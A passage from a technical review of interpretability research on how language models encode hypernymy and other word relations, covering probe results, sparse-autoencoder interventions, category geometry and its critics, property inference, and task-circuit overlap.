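The activations clearly contain some information about direction, at least in Llama. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both orders of a word pair and could be right for only one, so its accuracies on the two orders would add up to at most 1. The actual probe's accuracies on Llama add up to 1.69 for hypernymy and 1.54 for hyponymy. Word order affects the probe's input even though that input is an average over the whole sentence. Attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so "animal" has a different vector after "dog" than before it.

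Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy, because reversing the word pairs lowers the probes' accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponymy. However, the correct answer for a reversed hyponymy pair is "hypernymy". If the rows of results follow the original pairs, as the description of the test implies, Llama's probe identifies hypernymy with an accuracy of 0.88 on original pairs and 0.65 on reversed ones. For hyponymy, the figures are 0.89 and 0.81, so the probe recognises hypernymy less reliably than hyponymy on reversed pairs.

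The choice of words could also explain the result. Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation in opposite directions, so researchers could have used the same word pairs for both. Diera and Scherp used sets that didn't overlap, which prevents leakage, but one set may contain easier words. Training on both orders of every pair, while keeping the test words out of training, would remove any difference in difficulty between the sets.

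The paper is also inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy. Its description of the dataset gives "dog" followed by "animal" as an example of a hypernym pair, but its reversal test labels "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy. One of these examples is probably a mistake, since the high accuracy before reversal makes it unlikely that the training and test labels ran in opposite directions. The text doesn't show which example is wrong, so it is unclear whether the more stable relation puts the specific word first, as in "roses are a type of flower", or the general word first.

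### Adding and removing features

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how many parts of the activation carry the relation. To study this, Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of features from a dictionary. Their dictionary has 32,768 features, only a few of which are active for any input. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, but training doesn't guarantee this.

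For each relation, they ranked the features by the size of their weight in a linear probe and selected the top 256 in Llama and the top 296 in the smaller models, slightly less than 1% of the dictionary. To test *sufficiency*, they injected the selected features into a sentence with unrelated words and checked whether these features alone could make the probe detect the relation. To test *necessity*, they set the features to zero in a sentence that contains the relation and checked whether the probe could still detect it.

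They measured both effects as changes in a margin, the probe's score for the target relation *t* minus its highest score for any other relation, leaving out the "unrelated" class:

$$\text{margin} = \text{score}_t - \max_{c \neq t} \text{score}_c$$

They also counted changes in the probe's answer. For injection, they report the increase in the share of sentences that the probe classified as the target relation. For removal, they report the drop rate, which is the share of all test sentences that the probe classified correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. The table shows the results for Llama, with margins in standardized units.

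| Relation | Injection: change in margin | Injection: rise in share classified as the relation | Removal: change in margin | Removal: drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | +1.88 | 0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | +2.97 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | +3.07 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | +2.14 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |

The effects were much weaker in the smaller models, where injection raised the share by at most 0.25 in Pythia and 0.09 in GPT-2. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect in every model, so the probe does depend on the selected features.

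### Is hypernymy stored redundantly?

Diera and Scherp argue that hypernymy is easy to add but hard to remove because the model encodes it in many features. If 256 features are enough to signal hypernymy but many others carry the same information, removing those 256 will do little damage. On this account, hyponymy depends on fewer features, so it is easier to remove.

The injection figures add little to this comparison. The probe has to assign every unrelated sentence to one of the four relations, so the four shares add up to 1 before injection. Perfect injection would raise each share to 1, so the four rises would add up to 3. Llama's rises add up to 2.89. If all four figures come from the same layer, injection worked almost every time, and the difference between 0.69 and 0.75 mostly reflects how often the probe chose each relation before injection.

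The drop rates are also close, at 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy, but they aren't directly comparable, because only sentences the probe classified correctly at first can count as drops. The paper doesn't report the SAE probe's initial accuracy, but the best accuracies of the ordinary probes (0.75 for hypernymy and 0.84 for hyponymy) give a rough estimate. Dividing the drop rates by these accuracies gives 47% for hypernymy and 49% for hyponymy. By this estimate, removing the features made the probe misclassify about half of the sentences it had classified correctly for each relation.

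In GPT-2, a clear gap remains after the same correction, with about 7% of correct answers lost for hypernymy and 22% for hyponymy. But the interventions had little effect on GPT-2 overall, and Diera and Scherp base their argument mainly on Llama.

The margins are better evidence. Removing the features lowers Llama's margin by 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy, and the confidence intervals are far apart. The margin also falls more for hyponymy in the smaller models, by 0.29 compared with 0.08 in GPT-2 and by 0.36 compared with 0.10 in Pythia. The two relations seem to differ consistently, at least as these probes separate them.

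It is less clear why the drop rates are so similar when the average margin losses differ fivefold. One possibility is that many hypernymy sentences start with small margins. A loss of 0.18 is enough to change the probe's prediction if the margin is only 0.1, while a hyponymy sentence with a margin of 1.5 would still be classified correctly after a loss of 0.94. Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. The ranking ignores the sign of the weights, so some of the selected features count against the relation, and removing them raises the margin.

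Even a small average loss doesn't establish redundancy. The margin compares the score for hypernymy with that of the highest-scoring alternative, which may often be hyponymy. If some of the removed features indicate that one word is a category of the other, but not which, removing them could lower both scores and hardly change the difference. The result also depends on the probe's weights. When several features carry the same information, training can spread the weight over all of them or put most of it on one, and both solutions can be equally accurate.

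A more direct test would be to remove the selected features and train a new probe on the rest. If the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, the new probe should recognise it almost as well as the old one did. If hyponymy depends on a compact set of features, a new probe for hyponymy should do much worse. Removing progressively more features would show how redundant each relation is, because a more redundant relation would still be detectable after more removals.

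The results also depend on the wording of the sentences. Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and on the two words alone. Average accuracy over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 for the new sentence and 0.55 for the words alone. Best-layer accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for the new sentence but fell to 0.74 for the words alone. They conclude that the information remains available but the trained probes detect it less well in a new context. The high best-layer accuracy for the new sentence supports this, but probes that fail in so many layers after a minor change of wording must have learned something specific to the original sentences.

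### When the two words never meet

Cao and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B and several other models. They used nouns from real texts in which human annotators had marked the sense of each word, and took the two nouns in every pair from different sentences. The model therefore computed the vectors for "gym" and "building" separately, and the probe had to identify the relation by comparing them.

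Their probe gives each relation a matrix $W_r$ and calculates

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r \, e_v$$

where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the vectors for the two words. Unlike the linear score that Levy and colleagues analyzed, this one can depend on how the words fit together. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. This removes the part of the performance that comes only from knowing which relations are common in the data.

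For Llama, the F1 score above the control was 0.25 for hypernymy, 0.22 for hyponymy, 0.15 for antonymy and 0.10 for synonymy. Without subtracting the control, hypernymy scores 0.49. Antonymy was one of the hardest relations here, although Diera and Scherp's probe recognised it 98% of the time in the same model. The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that the model works out some relations between words when both appear in the same sentence, rather than storing them all in each word's vector. The studies also differ in that Cao and colleagues used only nouns, which have few antonyms, and took their main results from the final layer, where a model like Llama is mostly predicting the next word.

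The probe results were almost the same for hypernymy and hyponymy. In the reversal test, a pair counts only if the probe gives the right answer in both orders, and Llama scored 0.18 above the control for hypernymy and 0.17 for hyponymy. This counts against a general bias towards hypernymy in Llama, though a bias could still appear when the model processes both words together.

The information about direction came mostly from the words themselves. When Cao and colleagues replaced the vector for a word with the one for the token before it, which Llama computes without having seen the word, the reversal score fell by 0.17 on average. Disrupting the attention to the surrounding sentence lowered it by only 0.02 or less. The probe may therefore be judging which of the two words is more general, much like the older classifiers. Its formula doesn't prevent this. If all word vectors have a similar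 component along some direction *c*, a matrix of the form $W_r = c \, g^\top$ gives

$$z_r = (e_w \cdot c)(g \cdot e_v)$$

The first factor is then nearly constant, and the score depends almost entirely on whether the second word looks like a category.

The probe seems to depend on closeness in meaning as well as generality. Cao and colleagues trained it only on direct links, such as gym and building, and tested it on pairs several steps apart, such as gym and object. Scores fell as the distance grew, and at nine steps Llama scored below the control. A probe that detected only generality should have done well on the distant pairs, since "object" is more general than "building".

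### From the probe to the next word

Diera and Scherp acknowledge that all these interventions change a probe's answers and not necessarily the model's next word. The difference is large because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features it reads, so the effect of setting one feature to zero follows from its weight and value, without running the rest of the model.

Researchers have shown that features for other relations affect the model's output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features that tend to be active together. They found groups for concepts (such as particular countries) and for relations (such as "capital city"). Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and strengthening it made the model give answers that fit a different concept or relation.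 Most concept groups appeared from the first layer on, while the relation groups were concentrated in later layers.

The same experiment would work for hypernymy. If a group of features represents "is a type of", strengthening them after "Diamonds are usually made of" should make "gem" more likely and "carbon" less likely. Strengthening them should have a similar effect with roses and cars, and with categories that weren't used to choose the features. If they only worked for diamonds, they would probably represent a fact about gems.

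## Do models organize categories as a hierarchy and reason with it?

A model could recognise that "animal" is a hypernym of "bird" and still store every such pair separately. A hierarchy places categories relative to one another, with robins under birds and birds under animals. Researchers have looked for this structure in the geometry of models' vectors and tested whether models use it to draw conclusions.

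### How a category becomes a vector

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of the computation, where the model multiplies its final vector by one column of the output matrix for each token. If $\ell$ is the final vector and $g(y)$ is the column for token *y*, the log odds between two tokens are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{robin})}{P(\text{dog})} = \ell \cdot \big(g(\text{robin}) - g(\text{dog})\big)$$

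The vector for "animal", $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, is something a researcher can add to $\ell$ to make animal words more likely. Park and colleagues require that adding it leave other choices alone, including the choice between different animals. Since robins and dogs are both animals, the odds between them must not change:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \big(g(\text{robin}) - g(\text{dog})\big) = 0$$

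Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. By the same argument, all the words that don't name animals share a dot product with it, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ so that its dot product with each animal word equals its own squared length. Fixing the lengths this way makes it meaningful to subtract one category's vector from another's.

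### Why a hierarchy should produce right angles

The step from "animal" to "bird" is the difference $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$. It separates birds from other animals, so it should point in the same direction as differences like $g(\text{robin}) - g(\text{dog})$. But $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is perpendicular to all of those differences, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

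As a two-dimensional example, let $g(\text{robin}) = (1, 1)$, $g(\text{dog}) = (1, -1)$ and $g(\text{rock}) = (0, 0)$, with $\ell_{\text{animal}} = (1, 0)$ and $\ell_{\text{bird}} = (1, 1)$. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the final vector raises the logits of "robin" and "dog" by 1 each and leaves "rock" unchanged. The step from "animal" to "bird" is $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, although $\ell_{\text{bird}}$ itself is 45 degrees from $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Adding the step raises the logit of "robin" by 1 and lowers the logit of "dog" by 1.

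The weak point in the derivation is the claim that the step points in the same direction as the differences between words. The step is a change to the model's final vector, while the differences are between columns of the output matrix, and the two need not align. Park and colleagues assume that they do in a particular set of coordinates. They estimate these coordinates by whitening, which subtracts the average column and then rescales the columns so that they vary equally in every direction. Without the rescaling, the right angles disappear in the model they tested.

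A similar argument gives the shape formed by the vectors for a set of categories. A model should be able to make fish more likely without changing the odds between birds and mammals. If the three vectors lay on a single line, no movement along it could do this, so they must form a triangle. Four categories form a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is a simplex. The triangle for birds, mammals and fish should be perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, because moving within it changes which kind of animal the word names but not whether it names an animal.

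### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. To check that a category has a vector, they fitted one to 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. The theory predicts a projection of 1 for members and 0 for other words. On average, held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. Llama-3 8B gave similar results.

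They also calculated how adding the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant versus animal, changes the log odds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
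| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, as the theory predicts, but individual pairs do change. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often shift by a factor of about three in either direction. These numbers come directly from multiplying vectors, so they describe the output matrix and not the model's behaviour on any prompt.

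The main prediction is that each category's vector is at a right angle to the vector from that category to one of its subcategories. Park and colleagues measured the cosine between the two and found that it was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as predicted.

### Would any categories give the same result?

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, or 0.02 in Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and simplices are therefore expected by default. It repeats the plots with nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and again with the random output matrix of an untrained model, and gets similar pictures both times.

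The critique also contains a simple argument for why made-up hierarchies work. Take six tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and call the first three "bleggs". Call the first of these, **a**, a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3, and the vector for "lant" is **a**. The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and the dot product of "blegg" with itself is 3/9, which is also 1/3. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the step from "blegg" to "lant" is perpendicular to "blegg", although neither category means anything. (The critique uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, which gives −2 instead of zero, but the average is the length that the theory requires.)

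Park and colleagues responded with new controls. In one, they replaced each category's true parent with a random one, and the cosine moved far from zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. If a subcategory's vector were perpendicular to its parent's and equally long, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to subcategory would be about −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the subcategory's vector contains the whole of the parent's vector.

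The blegg example shows that the cosine can also be zero because the parent's vector is calculated from a set of words that includes the subcategory's words. Shuffling the columns confirmed this, since the right angles remained even though the categories had become meaningless. Park and colleagues then calculated each vector from its own random 70% of the category's words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the subcategory's sample. With shuffled columns, the cosine fell to about −0.2. This is roughly what chance predicts, since the arithmetic gives −0.24 for unrelated perpendicular vectors when the parent has twice as many words as the subcategory. With the real columns, the cosine stayed near zero.

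The last control is good evidence that the result depends on meaning. The words in a real category resemble each other, so leaving out 30% of them barely changes the category's vector. The control is weaker evidence for a hierarchy. A category's average is the weighted average of its subcategories' averages, so the differences between it and them must sum to zero when weighted the same way. Words that merely cluster by meaning would therefore produce much of the pattern.

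The critics also object that words for joy score around zero on the vector for sadness, when opposites ought to score below zero. But the theory predicts zero for every word outside a category, including opposites. In a reply, Park calculated vectors for both emotions and found a cosine of 0.68 between the "sadness" vector and the difference between the two vectors, so related vectors are not always at right angles. The critics have the better case on simplices, because a handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will practically always form one. Park replies that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at its corner of the simplex. They do so only approximately.

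### Which words appear together

If the geometry reflects meaning, the model may still not have learned anything special about hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that a much simpler process produces the same pattern. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies would predict. On average, this excess falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps *d* between the words. For a small hierarchy of organisms they use

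$$f(d) = 1.967 \, e^{-1.235 d}$$

"Bird" and "animal" are one step apart and get a value of 0.57. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart and get 0.17, while "bird" and "flower" are four steps apart and get 0.01.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a fixed vector, and the dot products of these vectors approximate such values. Nava and Wyart found the directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors. All the words have the same sign along the first direction. The second separates plants from animals, because words within either branch have much more in common than words in different branches. The next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish, so the directions follow the order of the hierarchy, from broad distinctions to fine ones.

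Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on thousands of small WordNet hierarchies with 15 words each. The main directions in both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling. They then built vectors from the exponential formula alone and measured the cosines from Park and colleagues' test, which were also close to zero but not exactly zero. The right angles therefore don't require a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. However, the theory covers only fixed word vectors and the test left out ambiguous words, so the results don't explain what a transformer does with "plant" once the context has settled its meaning.

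### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The output matrix is the same for every prompt, but the hypernymy circuit works on vectors that the model computes as it processes the prompt. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in those vectors in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used five subject areas, including organisms, locations and professions, and kept only the examples that the models answered correctly.

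Their method builds on the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations. For each level of each hierarchy, they calculated a linear map from a member's vector to its category's vector. Running the map backwards gave each category a direction that its members should share. They then tested these directions on branches they had not used to calculate the map. For locations, for example, they calculated the map from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested the directions on Asia and Africa.

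Accuracy is the share of members that score highest on the direction for their own category. To test whether the directions affect the output, the researchers subtracted one category's direction from the member's vector at every layer and added another's. They counted the change as a success if the new category became more probable than the old one. The table shows the results for organisms, the subject closest to ordinary hypernymy.

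| Model | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the Llama models, the directions often control the answer, which probe results alone can't establish. In Qwen3 14B, they identify the category almost as well but rarely change the answer. That model may rely on other information, or the intervention may have been too weak. The categories assigned at different levels are also sometimes inconsistent. Using the directions for Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean, but then as a fish instead of a mammal.

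Sakata and colleagues found that the relevant information occupies roughly 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions, with a different set for each subject area. Categories are arranged similarly within each set, so the models seem to have several hierarchies with the same shape rather than a single "is a type of" operation for all subjects. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) reports something similar for the relation between parts and wholes in Llama 2 7B, with only hints of a linear structure for the relation in general but a clearer one for particular groups, such as parts of vehicles or mammals.

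The geometry also matters for sparse autoencoders. Park and colleagues point out that if a dictionary has separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", their vectors point in similar directions and are hard to tell apart. They suggest using "animal" together with the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and to "bird". In the two-dimensional example, this replaces (1, 0) and (1, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1). A robin then needs two active features instead of one, so ordinary training, which rewards few active features, discourages this arrangement. A sparse autoencoder would need a different objective or structure to learn it reliably.

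### Do models pass properties down the hierarchy?

Someone who learns that all birds have a certain hormone can conclude that robins have it, but psychologists disagree about how people reach that conclusion. People might recall that a robin is a bird, or they might judge how similar robins are to birds in general. In a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, people were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

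In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested whether models extend a category's properties to its members. They used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They told the model that, for example, birds are "daxable", an invented word, and asked whether robins are daxable too. The test had 2,016 pairs of a category and a member. For each category, they added as many non-members as members, half of them very similar to the category and half very dissimilar.

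Similarity was measured with vectors for word senses from a language model and with vectors based on people's judgments of which of three things is the odd one out. By the second measure, a bee is more similar to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that used similarity alone would therefore be more likely to extend a made-up property such as "daxable" from birds to bees than from birds to penguins.

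The models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They mostly answered yes for true members even when similarity was low, so category membership affected their answers. When the question was about a different invented property from the one in the premise, they answered no 83% to 98% of the time, which shows that they weren't just reacting to a related pair of words.

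The probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-sense measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human judgments. The second range probably overstates the effect because Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the vector for "bird" by averaging the vectors of individual birds. This makes members similar to their category partly by construction, so a model that answered based on membership alone would also show a correlation.

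The errors on non-members are clearer evidence. Both versions of the test contain the same true members but different similar non-members. Accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower in the version that uses non-members people judge to be similar to the category. Since non-members make up half the pairs, accuracy on them alone was 8 to 14 points lower.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for the part of the activations responsible. The method takes two prompts with different answers, such as one about birds and robins and one about birds and chairs. It searches for a small set of directions such that copying the activations along them from one prompt into the other also transfers the answer. To separate membership from similarity, the researchers ran the search on selected subsets of the pairs and tested the resulting directions on others. The directions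 carried both kinds of information, and the researchers concluded that the two are entangled in the models.

The models' answers therefore distinguish membership from similarity fairly well, but this method couldn't find separate representations for them. The models may have no separate representation of membership, or the search may have mixed the two, since it looks for any directions that transfer the answer and members are usually similar to their category.

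### When the prompt states the hierarchy

A syllogism states all the category facts in the prompt, so it tests reasoning without requiring stored knowledge, whereas property inheritance requires the model to supply facts such as that robins are birds. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used prompts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the answer is C. They chose GPT-2 Medium because it did more than five times as well on the task as GPT-2 Small.

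The main difficulty is that "all A are" has already appeared once, followed by B, so repeating the text gives the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that earlier heads detect that B occurs twice. Head 10 in layer 11 then reads B and lowers B's logit, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. The model arrives at C by ruling out B, which works for the syllogism but is nothing like moving up a hierarchy from A to B to C.

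The same heads are still necessary when words replace the letters, but heads that encode world knowledge also contribute. From "All pilots are people. All people are blond", it follows that all pilots are blond, but knowledge about real people can interfere with that conclusion. Even when the prompt contains every premise, the model doesn't fully separate the argument's form from what it has learned about the words.

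### Building the relations in

Researchers can also train a model to represent word relations instead of looking for them afterwards. An early example is Balaur, a set of BERT-like models that Mircea trained with WordNet in 2023. During training, Balaur maps each word's internal vector into a separate space for each relation. In the hypernymy space, the mapped vector for "dog" should be close to "animal" and far from unrelated concepts. A single space couldn't represent every relation, because "hot" would have to be close to "cold" to represent antonymy but far from it to represent synonymy.

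The models also became better at predicting hidden words, so the extra structure didn't harm ordinary language modelling. Their better results on hypernymy tasks support the idea that changing how a model represents word relations changes its answers. However, the training may have helped simply by giving the models facts from WordNet. The results also don't show that models without this training rely on a similar structure.

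## Do word meaning and grammar use distinct circuits?

Knowing that a rose is a flower depends on word meaning, while choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet" depends on grammar. A language model might handle both with the same parts, as the human brain seems to, or with separate ones. Hanna and colleagues tested this on five larger models in a study released in 2025 and published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. They compared the circuits in two ways and got different answers. The hypernymy circuit shares more of its connections with circuits for keeping track of people and objects than with circuits for grammar. But when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, the hypernymy circuit grouped with the grammar circuits.

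### Formal and functional competence

The study tests an idea from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. "The capital of France are Paris" contains a formal error. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. An example of a functional error is "The capital of France is Rome".

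Formal competence includes grammar and lexical semantics, which is knowing how to use words according to their meanings. General knowledge about concepts is part of functional competence. Hypernymy is close to the boundary between the two, because someone who didn't know that roses are flowers would misuse the word "rose" and also lack a fact about plants.

Some evidence for the distinction comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on what such models understand, describes how people with limited formal competence can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the adult brain wouldn't show that language and thought develop separately, and that language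 may influence thought in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't measure. This objection is fair for claims about human development, but researchers can still ask whether a trained model has separate mechanisms, however they arose.

Mahowald and colleagues found that language models were surprisingly good at formal tasks but unreliable at functional ones. They suggested that a model might need mechanisms specialized for formal competence to use language as people do. Engineers could build such a separation into a model, or it could emerge during training. Hanna and colleagues studied models without a built-in separation, so they looked for an emergent one. If they found none, new architectures or training methods might be worth trying, but if they found one, separation alone would evidently not be enough to make a model good at functional tasks.

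### What the brain evidence predicts

Neuroscientists use the term "language network" for the brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. The network responds to both speech and writing, works similarly across languages, and does not respond to arithmetic, music or computer code in the same way. It also doesn't seem to have separate parts for grammar and word meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues reported in 2020 that no part of it was selective for syntax (sentence structure) over word meaning.

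A model with the same organization would use some of the same parts for hypernymy and subject-verb agreement, and different parts to track which object is in which box. The hypothesis predicts that formal circuits resemble each other and that they differ from functional ones. Finding that every task has its own circuit would confirm only the second prediction.

Hanna and colleagues, who take no position themselves, cite critics of this picture of the brain. Some think it relies too heavily on fMRI, a type of brain scan that tracks blood flow, and others question the split between formal and functional language use.

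Researchers also disagree about the role of syntax within the network. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* reports that the network responds to sentences with locally scrambled words much as it does to normal ones, provided that nearby words can still combine. The paper favours the view that people can combine word meanings partly or fully without building a syntactic structure. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* instead proposes that people mentally restore the order of the scrambled words as they read. It concludes that the network combines meanings through syntax, though in both accounts the same network handles meaning and structure.

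Other experiments vary syntax while holding meaning constant. Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, placed the nouns "lamps, dolls, guitars" either in a sentence about a man who hoards them or in a longer list of unrelated nouns. They measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and found more activity for the sentence at around 250 to 300 milliseconds. Matar, Dirani and colleagues (2021), in *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax within conceptually matched Arabic expressions*, used Arabic because it can express "a purple chair", "the chair is purple" and "the purple chair" with the same two words and zero, one or two definite articles. They found that the left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to the difference.

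These results show that some brain activity depends on syntax when the words stay the same, but not that the same regions ignore word meaning. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax, and Context* found that models trained on semantic features and models trained on syntactic ones could both predict activity across a wide network, though the balance between them varied by region.

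fMRI also measures the brain at a much coarser scale than a circuit made of individual connections. Each measurement pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same spot while using different cells within it. Hypernymy and agreement could therefore have different circuits in a model even if they would appear to share a region at the resolution of a brain scan.

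### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks. They left out the sound patterns of language, which can't be tested in a text-only model, and social reasoning, because models were generally poor at it. The last column gives the range of accuracy across the five models.

| Task | Type of competence | Example prompt | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
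| Subject-verb agreement | Formal: syntax | The keys on the cabinet | are | 0.92–0.98 |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal: syntax | The heroine went home because | she | 0.98–1.00 |
| Negative polarity items | Formal: syntax | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") | 0.98–1.00 |
| Wug test | Formal: morphology | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults | 0.86–0.93 |
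| Hypernymy | Formal: lexical semantics | Roses are a type of | flower | 0.97–0.99 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Functional: following a situation | Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave some water to | Bob | 0.55–0.79 |
| Entity tracking | Functional: following a situation | Box F contains the (after a sentence that puts an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q) | apple | 0.42–0.99 |
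| Colored objects | Functional: following a situation | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. What color is the textbook? | orange | 0.55–1.00 |
| Greater-than | Functional: formal reasoning | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Country-Capital | Functional: world knowledge | France, whose capital, | Paris | 0.93–0.97 |

They also included the reverse task, Capital-Country, which makes eleven circuits per model.

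The study's text and its accuracy table give different versions for the Qwen model, 2 and 2.5. Version 2 is somewhat more likely because the text cites the Qwen2 technical report, although the table's label could have come directly from the experiments. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main results, which are averages over all five models.

For each model and task, the researchers scored every edge with EAP-IG on 500 examples. They then ranked the edges by absolute score and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that was at least 85% faithful. They preferred circuits to earlier methods that search for language-selective neurons, because a circuit must be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

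The circuits differ widely in size. The one for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the one for colored objects contains 3.00%. Llama-3 8B has about 1.6 million edges under the counting rule that gives GPT-2 small 32,491, so circuits with these percentages of its edges would have roughly 11,000 and 48,000.

Some of the functional circuits come from tasks that the models often get wrong. OLMo is right on only 42% of the entity-tracking prompts and 55% of the colored-object prompts, and Llama is right on 55% of the IOI prompts. Hanna and colleagues note that if a model can't do a task, there may be no mechanism to find. Their scores are differences in logits, so a model can still give the right object a higher logit than the wrong one when its top answer is something else. But the models behave more consistently on the formal tasks.

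### Which connections the circuits share

Most pairs of circuits overlap little. The median edge IoU (shared edges divided by the edges in either circuit) is 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. Pairs of formal circuits therefore overlap slightly more, but Hanna and colleagues consider the difference small. The five formal tasks form only ten pairs, and four of these involve hypernymy.

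Nearly all of the overlaps are still far above chance. Two circuits that each contain a random 3% of the edges would each share about 3% of their edges with the other, for an IoU of about 0.015. But this baseline is easy to beat, because some edges probably matter for almost any prompt, such as those that carry the input to the first MLP. The circuits for two unrelated tasks would therefore also have an IoU well above 0.015.

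The clearest similarities are between circuits for tasks with similar structures. The circuits for Country-Capital and Capital-Country have an IoU of 0.43. Those for IOI, entity tracking and colored objects have an average pairwise IoU of 0.27, and earlier work on GPT-2 Medium also found overlap between the IOI and colored objects circuits. In all three tasks, the prompt mentions several people or things and the model has to repeat the right word from it.

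The researchers listed each task's IoU with every other task, then grouped the tasks using an algorithm that repeatedly merges the tasks or groups with the most similar lists. The algorithm grouped subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items and the wug test together, then added greater-than. It grouped hypernymy with IOI, entity tracking and colored objects. If the models had a single region for formal competence, hypernymy should have joined the grammar tasks before greater-than did.

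### How size limits overlap

The size of a circuit affects this result. The IoU of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller one divided by the size of the larger one. For subject-verb agreement and colored objects, the limit is

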